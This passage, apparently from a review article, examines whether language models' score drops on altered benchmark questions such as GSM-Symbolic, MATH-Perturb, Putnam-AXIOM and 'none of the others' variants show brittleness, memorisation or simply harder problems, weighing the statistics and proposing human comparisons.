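Mirzadeh and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean taking logical steps towards a new goal, and "pattern matching" to mean finding similar problems in the training data and repeating the steps of their solutions. A model that relies on pattern matching could do well on familiar questions and fail when the pattern no longer fits.

They point to how much scores varied across the 50 sets, even though the method for each question never changed. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and the gap for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Changing the numbers also lowered scores more than changing only the names. On NoOp questions, models tended to turn any statement with a number in it into a calculation. For example, they often multiplied when a question mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

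Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reply in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that much of this variation is to be expected by chance. The usual standard-error formula treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. For Gemma2-9b-it, which averaged 79.1% on the sets of 100 questions, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the actual figure across the 50 sets was 3.0. For GPT-4o it predicts 2.2 points, and the actual figure was 1.9. The scores therefore varied less than they would have if every question were equally uncertain, presumably because a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The formula also explains why scores vary more on harder versions, since chance variation grows as a score falls from near 100% towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken this increase as a sign that pattern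 matching was getting more difficult.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a coin-flip model is the wrong standard. A pupil who knows grade-school but not high-school mathematics might score 50% on a test with ten questions of each kind, and would score about 50% again on a similar test, because the pupil isn't guessing. Similarly, a model that understands a question should still solve it when only the names change, since the sums are identical. They found that Gemma2-9b instead failed some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly.

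A model that answers a question correctly but fails when Sophie becomes Maria is clearly brittle, even if a formula predicts how often this happens. But this instability doesn't show that the model matches patterns, because a solver that reasons correctly and sometimes makes mistakes would also get some versions right and others wrong. Gemma2-9b also scored far below the maximum, so its behavior tells us little about models that score 95%.

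Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether each model's drop in accuracy on the plain variants was larger than chance would produce. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals, and one did significantly better. None of these four was from OpenAI. To look for a general trend, they compared one model from each of seven families, since related models tend to make similar mistakes. The overall decline was significant for the largest model in each family (*p* = 0.047) but not for the smallest (*p* = 0.078), using the usual limit of 0.05. On NoOp, by contrast, all 25 models did significantly worse.

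### Allowing for easy and hard questions

Ivanova and colleagues had only total scores, so they could not match each variant with its original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the original questions and the plain variants on 20 of the 21 open models, which let them match each pair.

The 5,000 variants contain less information than 5,000 separate questions would. If a model understands the problem about Sophie's toys, it will probably solve most of the 50 variants, and if it misreads the story it may fail them all. A test that treats the answers as independent will therefore be overconfident. Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that gives every template its own level of difficulty and then estimates how much being a variant changes the chance of success:

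ln( P / (1 − P) ) = average + template effect + b × variant

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so *b* is the change in log-odds after adjusting for template difficulty. If *b* is zero, the model does equally well on both. To measure the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers refitted the regression 2,000 times for each model, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They counted the loss as significant if *b* was negative in nearly every repetition.

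Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. When researchers run 20 tests at the 5% level, they can expect about one false alarm even if there is no effect. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2 remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and its odds of answering a variant correctly were less than a quarter of its odds on the original.

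Długosz and colleagues conclude that the loss is much less common than the 2024 paper implied, but a loss that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In their results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change across all 20 was a loss of 5.3 points. Each model answered each original only once, so a single model's loss is hard to tell from chance. The 19 losses aren't independent evidence either, because all the models answered the same questions. If the 100 originals are a little easier than their variants, or if many models saw the originals in training, nearly every model will show a loss.

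The uncertainty is especially large for models with high scores. Phi-3-medium fell from 91.0% to 88.2% and Gemma-2-27b-it from 90.0% to 87.6%, and neither loss was significant. For Gemma-2-27b-it, the plausible effects range from an 86% decrease in the odds of a right answer to an 81% increase, which is too wide to count as evidence of robustness. Among the four models that scored above 85% on the originals, only Phi-3.5-mini had a significant loss, from 87.0% to 79.4%, and it was no longer significant after the correction.

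Running the models again also cast doubt on some of the original figures. The 2024 paper lists the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they had scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. In the new run, Gemma-7b scored 47.7% on the variants, a loss of 0.3 points rather than the published 24.4. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version also share a score in the 2024 paper, and Llama3-8b's published gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6 in the new run. Długosz and colleagues think the differences between the two studies may come from updated model files or small details of the prompt, but someone may have copied one model's results into another's row. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are two of the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues had found a significant difference.

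Długosz and colleagues tested no closed models, none with more than 27 billion parameters and none newer than the 2024 study. They also left out the versions with added clauses and irrelevant details. Their results weaken the case that new names and numbers expose a general failure of reasoning, but have no bearing on the NoOp result, where the strongest models had their largest drops in accuracy.

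### Larger numbers

The template for Sophie's toys cannot produce the original question, because it requires at least 100 toys in total and at least 85 bouncy balls, while the original Sophie had 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower accuracy. They measured how often two small models got additions of various lengths right, then worked out each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, that chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's published loss of 5.9 points across all the variants. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover one template and may not apply to the other 99.

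Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates and found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below some cut-off is 12 percentage points lower in the variants, and no cut-off gives a larger gap. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

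To see whether the larger numbers mattered, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over all whole numbers n written as digits in the question

Sophie's original question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a γ of 5.1, while the variant about Maria contains 47, 23, 68 and 259, which gives 7.3. The researchers added γ to their regression for the eight models that had shown a significant loss. Larger numbers were associated with more errors in four of these models. With γ included, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four models, three of which were also in the first group. γ is a rough measure because it ignores fractions and decimals and treats an easy addition the same as a hard division.

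Mirzadeh and colleagues had also considered arithmetic and decided it was unlikely to account for the largest losses. They found that 98.9% of the calculations Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the final answer wrong, arithmetic errors alone would lower the model's score to 95.7% on the originals and 93.4% on the variants. This 2.3-point gap is less than a third of the 7.9-point loss that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for the model, but about two thirds of the 3.4-point loss that Długosz and colleagues found.

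A model that makes more mistakes with longer numbers has a real weakness, which matters to someone who uses it for invoices. But it isn't brittleness as defined here if the variant demands more arithmetic than the original. The distinction is not always clear, because larger numbers may affect more than the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Safal Shrestha and colleagues that used GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, and found that these numbers often disrupt a model's reasoning as well. Leaving the sums to a calculator might therefore not fix the problem.

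### Different causes in different models

To find out why the eight models had lost points, Długosz and colleagues changed the eight solved examples at the start of the prompt. In one version they reworded the solutions. In another they laid out each solution under headings, with the known quantities first and then the quantity to find. In a third they wrote the solutions as short Python programs, so that the model had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic. In a fourth they used Python with headings. These are the results for five of the eight models, with the score on the originals first and the score on the variants second.

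| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | With headings | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 → 79.4 | 73.0 → 72.8 | 77.0 → 76.2 | 81.0 → 76.6 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 |

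The clearest case is phi-2. Its score fell 20 points on the variants with the standard prompt, more than any other model's, and 17 points with headings. But when it only had to write the program, it did slightly better on the variants than on the originals. Evidently it could set up the new problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

With gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, the loss was significant only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models repeat patterns from their training data, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for language models in general. The evidence is fairly thin, though. Gemma-2-9b lost 7.9 points with the standard prompt and 5.5 with reworded examples, and these losses are not very different, even though only the first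 is statistically significant.

Długosz and colleagues suggest that gemma-2b has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, because adding headings that list the quantities closed the gap between its scores on the original questions and the variants. But the gap closed mostly because the headings lowered its score on the original questions from 19% to 12%. Its score on the variants improved only slightly. Llama-3-8B did poorly after any change to the wording of the examples and often gave no answer. The researchers compare this to a person who fails at two tasks by attempting both at once.

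Phi-3.5-mini had the highest scores of the eight models. Rewording the examples lowered its score by 14 points on the original questions but by less than 7 on the variants, which nearly closed the gap between them. One would expect this if the model had seen the original questions in training in something like the standard format, and had an advantage only when both the question and the format were familiar. But the experiment wasn't designed to test for memorised questions, and Długosz and colleagues don't offer this explanation for Phi-3.5-mini.

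### New questions as a check on memory

Changing the numbers catches a model that has memorised only the answers. But a model that has memorised the solution to Sophie's problem, which is to add the first three numbers and subtract the sum from the fourth, will pass all 50 variants without understanding the story.

Entirely new questions avoid this. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe GSM1k as a set of newly written problems that mirrors the style and complexity of GSM8K to reveal models that have adapted too closely to the original test. A model that can do grade-school mathematics should score about the same on both sets, so one that scores much better on GSM8K has probably benefited from seeing its questions, or close copies of them, during training.

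Comparing scores on GSM8K and a set of new questions works only if the two sets are equally difficult, which is harder to ensure than with templates. A variant made from a template keeps the steps of its original, so testers can check the two side by side. New questions have no originals, so testers have to match the sets as a whole, for instance by the number of steps or by how well people do on them. If the new questions are slightly harder, every model will seem to have memorised GSM8K. A gap that appears in some models but not in others of similar ability is better evidence of memorisation, because extra difficulty should affect them all.

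Mirzadeh and colleagues say GSM1k's makers did not release it to other researchers. Withholding the questions keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking how closely their difficulty matches that of GSM8K.

### Whether an irrelevant detail is a fair test

School word problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, so pupils learn to use everything they are given. Models learn from the same kind of material. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data mostly contained questions with no unnecessary information. When a question mentions that five kiwis were small, a reader may reasonably assume that the detail matters and conclude that those five shouldn't be counted.

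This defence works better for some of the published examples than for others. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3, and the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating items doesn't change what they cost, but the wording makes the comparison depend on the donation, so leaving them out is understandable.

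In another example, Liam buys erasers, notebooks and paper for $291 at today's prices, and the question includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. No sensible reading of the question gives that answer. The kiwi problem is less clear-cut, but the small kiwis should still be counted because the question is how many kiwis Oliver has.

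*GSM-Symbolic* doesn't say how many of the NoOp questions are like the one about bread and how many are like the one about Liam, and outsiders can't count them because Apple never released the set. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to answer the question with a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the published examples to write an irrelevant detail for each of 1,000 plain variants, and 945 of the results were usable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each detail was truly irrelevant. The post tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

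On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the details as truly irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about three times as many as irrelevant, and the losses on those questions were also not distinguishable from zero.

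GPT-4o's result is especially informative because the post used the version that was current when the 2024 paper came out. That model had lost 32 points on Apple's questions but lost almost nothing on the selected ones, so the difference must come from the questions rather than from progress in AI. Accuracy on the full set still fell by about as much as in 2024, so newer models still seem to have the problem, if it is one.

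The post concludes that models were making a reasonable guess about what the question meant. Some of the rejected details support this. One says that officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This changes the score, so a model that used it was right and the answer key was wrong. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, and another that the same bags had held 8 kg the previous season. A careful reader would ignore both, just as they should ignore last year's prices in the question about Liam.

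The selection may therefore have removed fair but tricky questions along with faulty ones. A language model judged which details might mislead a solver, and the same details could well mislead both it and the models under test. Removing every question with a detail that looks misleading is bound to leave easy ones. The two judges also often disagreed (kappa 0.32). The post does establish that an irrelevant statement alone no longer causes these models trouble, and didn't for GPT-4o either. It doesn't establish how many of the answers marked wrong on the other 828 questions were real mistakes.

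Testing people on the same questions could settle much of this. If adults who solve the original questions also subtract the small kiwis a third of the time, the NoOp questions are ambiguous. If they almost never do, the models have a weakness that people don't share. *GSM-Symbolic* compares models with an ideal grade-school pupil but reports no human scores.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models, Llama-3-8B and a Phi-3 model, eight solved NoOp problems before asking a new one. All eight solutions ignored the irrelevant detail, so a cooperative reader should have known to do the same. Llama-3-8B did no better than without the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another test, the examples were eight variants of the question being asked, without the irrelevant detail. These generally didn't help either, though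 some weaker models improved a great deal. The paper doesn't report the same test for the OpenAI models, which may be better at inferring from examples that they should ignore the detail.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a better control. It pairs each NoOp detail in a newly built set with a filler sentence that contains the same number only as description, so nothing suggests using it in the calculation. In the kiwi problem, the filler might mention that Oliver wore a shirt with a 5 on it. The filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when models wrote out their reasoning and by 6.7 points when they answered directly, while the NoOp details lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. Filler without any digits made no measurable difference.

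A reader who assumes that every detail matters might subtract the small kiwis, but has no reason to subtract the number on a shirt. So when models write out their reasoning, about half of the loss on these questions seems to come from the mere presence of an irrelevant number, which looks like brittleness. The other half depends on what the detail seems to imply, and could be a mistake or a fair interpretation.

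Tests in Bangla found similar results, although the models scored further below the maximum. *DAGGER* (2026) added several kinds of distracting information to Bangla maths problems. The most harmful kind gave quantities that belonged to another person or object, which a reader has little reason to include. Models that reason at length before answering lost fewer points than ordinary ones, but they still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 and used about five times as much text. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, averaged only 71.4%. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in school problems often led Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two strongest models it tested, to wrong conclusions. But even without such details, every model it tested scored below 50% on problems with four or more steps.

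## Harder variants and the difference between difficulty and brittleness

Models get more hard questions wrong than easy ones, even on unmodified tests. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.4% of the easy questions on Japan's national medical exam, 97.3% of the moderate ones and 93.2% of the difficult ones. Its error rate was about four times as high on the difficult questions as on the easy ones. A model can likewise score lower on a harder version of a benchmark simply because the questions are harder. The lower score shows brittleness only if the model had the ability that the harder version requires and failed anyway.

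GSM-Symbolic's added clauses made questions longer but kept the same kind of mathematics. A later benchmark, MATH-Perturb, includes problems with small changes that stop the original solution method from working.

### Small edits that defeat the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) modifies 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, one with a simple edit and one with a hard edit. After the simple edit, usually a change of numbers, the original method still works. The hard edit changes the text about as little, but the problem then requires a different and more difficult method. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised answer. A second annotator checked every new answer, and the researchers rechecked each problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key.

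One of the originals asks for the range of a function, which means all the values that y can take:

y = (x² + 3x + 2) / (x + 1)

The top of the fraction factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the function simplifies to y = x + 2. But x can't be −1, because the bottom would then be zero, so the range is every number except 1. The simple edit changes the bottom from x + 1 to x + 2. The function then simplifies to y = x + 1, and the range is every number except −1.

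The hard edit changes the bottom to x. Now nothing cancels, and dividing gives

y = x + 3 + 2/x

For positive x, the sum x + 2/x has a minimum of 2√2 at x = √2, so y is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. For negative x, y is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. The function takes no value between those two. GPT-4o treated the problem like the original, noted only that x can't be 0, and answered that the range was every number except 0.

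Huang and colleagues' illustration of these problems contains a mistake. For the original problem and the simple edit, it gives the forbidden value of x as the number missing from the range. A worked solution elsewhere in the paper excludes a value of y instead, so the mistake may appear only in the illustration.

### What the models lost

These are the scores of seven of the 18 models, in per cent. The models had to answer without running any code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems.

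| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Points lost, simple to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 15.8 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |

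The simple edits act as a control. Both edited versions were new to the models, so the gap between them comes from the change of method, not from unfamiliar numbers. The simple edits barely changed the scores of the two strongest models. o1-mini solved two more problems than before, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved four fewer. Gemini's decline came entirely from problems in MATH's training portion, which developers may use to train models, while its score on problems from the test portion rose slightly. Memory of the training problems could explain this, though the numbers are small.

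The hard edits raised o1-mini's errors from 14 to 60. The increase is far larger than chance would produce, but the new problems were harder by design. Annotators raised the degree of polynomials, removed symmetries that had made a problem easy, and enlarged numbers until trying every case was no longer feasible. Huang and colleagues didn't test people on the problems, so nobody knows how much a good mathematics student's score would drop.

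The size of the losses doesn't show whether the cause is difficulty or brittleness either. GPT-4o lost more percentage points than o1-mini, but o1-mini's log-odds fell far more, by 1.65 compared with 0.92. If the hard edits had added the same difficulty for every model, the simplest item-response formula would predict roughly equal falls in log-odds. But o1-mini made only 14 errors on the simple edits, so the estimate of its fall is very uncertain.

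### Old methods on new problems

Reading the wrong answers gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard edit but solved the original or the simple edit. They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, came from applying a remembered method or assumption that no longer fitted. They call this a new form of memorisation, in which models apply learned techniques without checking whether they are suitable.

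If the sample was 20 errors per model, the share caused by old methods could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. O1-mini failed the hard edit on 56 problems after solving an easier version. Forty per cent of 56 is about 22 problems, or 8% of the benchmark, so old methods might account for roughly half of its loss. The rest would be ordinary failures on harder problems, such as algebra slips and missed cases.

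Some of their examples are more convincing than others. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the solver must find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the first can sit on either side, which leaves one seat for the third. That gives 20 successful choices, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

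Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It solved this problem in half of 20 attempts, so it had the necessary ability. But only 30% of its mistakes involved the old condition, even though the researchers chose the problem to illustrate that effect.

One mistake by o1-mini is harder to attribute to difficulty. The original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation, and the hard version changes the equation and asks for the smallest such n. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10. It answered correctly in the other 15. Since it had done the harder mathematics and failed only to pick the smaller number, this is brittleness by any reasonable definition, although grading with partial credit would mostly hide it.

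Huang and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer to a hard edit matched the right answer to the original problem. This happened in 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors, 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61 and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171. The count includes some coincidences and leaves out cases like the range problem, where the old method gives a wrong answer that doesn't match the original one, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of why a model went wrong.

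In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking the hard version. o1-mini then solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers think the example misled the model, causing the new failures. But o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, and without a rerun that omits the example, we can't tell how many of those 24 failures were due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 problems and lost 27, so the example helped that model overall.

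### Altered competition problems

A drop in accuracy is much easier to interpret if the changed problem is no harder than the original. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) aimed to keep difficulty the same in this way. It contains 522 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. The researchers wrote programs that generate new versions of 100 of them, changing only variable names in 63 and also numbers in the other 37. They also reworded the problems.

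One problem from 2011 defines a kind of spiral on a grid and asks how many points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of one. The solution counts a few rows and columns along the edge of the grid. For coordinates from 0 to N, the total is

(N + 1) + N + N + (N − 1) + (N − 2) = 5N − 2

which gives 10,053 for N = 2011. A new version uses 4680 and has the answer 23,398. The larger number adds almost no work, because the solver needs the same insight and the same short sum.

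o1-preview, the strongest model, solved 41.9% of the full set. Gulati and colleagues report in their abstract that its accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the altered problems, but they give the drop as 17% in the results section. They also report that the other 18 models all did worse on the altered problems, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The margins come from five random versions of the same 100 problems, so they don't allow for the choice of problems. Nor did anyone test on people whether the altered versions are equally difficult. For the 63 problems with new variable names it is a safe assumption, apart from the rewording, and a separate score for those 63 would be the cleanest evidence of brittleness or memorisation.

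Gulati and colleagues also imitated contamination by giving a model extra training. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the original problems but only from 12% to 33% on the variants. Memorisation can therefore produce a gap of 47 points between problems of the same difficulty, but this doesn't show that it caused o1-preview's gap. The experiment also has little bearing on scores near the maximum, since no model solved even half the full set.

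### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed a change to multiple-choice tests that works in any subject. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. The model can no longer succeed by recognising the right answer. They applied this to 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 questions from a private Spanish university-entrance exam, and asked for answers without written reasoning. These are the scores of five models in English, in per cent.

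| Model | MMLU | MMLU, altered | Private exam | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

On average the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memory, and that this altered version of MMLU is far from saturated.

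The altered questions demand more knowledge, though, because answering them means establishing that three options are wrong rather than picking the best of four. Someone who can rule out two of the four has an even chance of guessing the right answer to the original question. In the altered version, the same person is left with one plausible wrong answer and "none of the others", and has to be sure enough to reject the plausible one.

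Lack of knowledge can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9%, since random guessing would give about 25%. The model evidently avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that "none of the above" is usually wrong. Such a habit is a weakness if it overrides what the model knows, but it also makes the test hard to interpret. "None of the others" is correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Testers could check for the habit by mixing in questions where the phrase replaces a wrong option.

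The case for memorisation is weaker than Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest. Models lost more accuracy on the public benchmark, MMLU, than on the private exam, as one would expect if they had seen MMLU in training, but the two also differ in subject matter. Average losses were slightly smaller on questions in their original language than on translations, contrary to what the researchers write. On MMLU, written in English, the loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the Spanish exam, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

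*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made the same change to 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and asked models to reason step by step. A clinician then checked whether "none of the other answers" was actually correct, and it was for only 68 questions. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best may still be defensible. Bad questions may be less common in other subjects, but Sánchez Salido and colleagues screened their questions with a program that looked for incompatible phrases, which wouldn't catch this problem.

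On the 68 checked questions, o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 questions each. The clinician's check rules out bad questions as the main explanation, and three of the six models started above 92%, close enough to the maximum for the result to be relevant to saturation. But Bedi and colleagues assume that the medical reasoning stays the same after the change, and no doctors took both versions to test that assumption.

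### Adding more wrong answers

Another way to change a multiple-choice question is to keep the right answer and add more wrong ones. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this to MMLU-Pro, which normally has ten options per question, to create MMLU-Robust, which has versions with 15 and 20. In one question the correct answer is −4, and the added options include 4, which has the wrong sign, and −14, which satisfies only part of the condition.

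Jin and colleagues built MMLU-Robust, despite its name, to control difficulty so they could study how a model's internal activity changes as questions get harder. They found that the activity becomes concentrated in fewer of the numbers that make up the model's final internal state. They used small open models that answered with a single letter, and they describe the extra answer options as making the task strictly harder. A lower score on MMLU-Robust is therefore weak evidence of brittleness.

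Part of any loss would come from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / n

A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest at random should score 55% with ten options and 52.5% with 20. If it knows 95% of the answers, its expected score falls by only about a quarter of a point. A larger drop could mean that the new options were plausible enough to mislead the model or matched its arithmetic mistakes. It could also mean that some of the "wrong" options were right. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) expanded questions to ten options, and its reviewers recorded 1,953 such cases among the questions from MMLU alone.

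The test would be more useful with a strong model that works out its answer before reading the options. Such a model should find −4 and look for it in the list, however long the list is. If it then chose 4 because 4 was available, the error would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the mathematics.

### Results from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of MATH-Perturb, Putnam-AXIOM's altered problems or the "none of the others" tests on models released in 2026. The leaderboard notes on MATH-Perturb's project page list only models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B.

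The closest substitutes are studies of models from 2025. *RIDE* (2025) introduced a method that uses item response theory to rewrite competition problems and make them harder. Across all the models tested, scores fell by an average of 21.7% of their original value. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same on the original and rewritten problems, with 90% on a 2024 competition and 100% on one from 2023. GPT-5 lost some points, but the 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

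Results on altered questions about what computer programs do are also mixed. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% on the original questions and 99.4% on the altered ones. But GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, did 17% worse on altered questions than GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model released four months earlier. Newer or larger models evidently aren't always more robust.

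The models that showed the older losses in mathematics are weak by current standards. GPT-4o solved 67% of Huang and colleagues' original problems. Newer models solve nearly all of MATH-500, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving research-level theorems. A system that can do that knows enough mathematics to solve a problem about seating ten people at a round table, so the losses of 2024's models are a poor guide to how it would perform. It might still make the mistake o1-mini made with the word "smallest". Rerunning the tests is worthwhile because any failures by such a strong model would be much harder to blame on difficulty.

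### How to separate the two explanations

Testers should start by giving the original and altered problems to people with relevant training. Each person should see only one version of any problem, since solving the original could help or mislead them on the altered one. If people's odds of success fall as much as the model's, difficulty is enough to explain the model's decline.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) compares models with physicians on 100 new medical questions that invite a habitual answer but need only basic knowledge. One question describes a patient on blood thinners, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66% under a two-hour limit, while the best models of the time scored between 48% and 52%. The questions were also hard for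 people, so the models' low scores alone would have exaggerated their weakness.

On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, the physicians averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%. On the other 80, the physicians averaged 73% and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 52%. The model scored about the same on both sets, so how hard people find the questions doesn't explain its errors on the easier ones. Choosing the 20 questions by the physicians' mistakes somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

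Testers who have human results can match difficulty by keeping only the altered problems that people solve about as often as the originals, then checking whether the model still does worse on them. Estimating difficulty from other models' scores would be easier but circular, because a weakness that all models share would count as difficulty. Difficulty for people can also differ from difficulty for models. In MATH-Perturb, every model solved at least one hard edit but failed both easier versions of the same problem, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their annotators had misjudged which problems are hard for models.

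Matching can't help when an edit makes a problem harder for everyone, as most of MATH-Perturb's hard edits probably do. Testers then need a third set, made up of newly written problems that people find as hard as the edited ones but that don't resemble any well-known problem. If o1-mini solved 79% of these, about its score on the hard edits, difficulty would explain the whole loss. If it solved 90%, about 11 points of the loss would come from the edited problems' resemblance to familiar ones. With 279 problems in each set, a difference between the two scores of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

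Finally, two people should independently sort the errors on both the edited and the new problems into arithmetic slips, missing knowledge and old methods that no longer apply. Because models sometimes misread questions that resemble no others, only the excess of such errors on the edited problems is evidence that the old version misled them. Running each failed problem 20 times, as Huang and colleagues did with two of theirs, shows whether the model can solve it at all. Some correct answers need checking too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns that memorisation alone can produce a correct answer, and Gulati and colleagues found that o1-preview often reached the right result through claims it never justified. This doesn't require an enormous effort, since o1-mini had only 56 failures of the relevant kind.

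## Typos, spacing and rewording on saturated benchmarks

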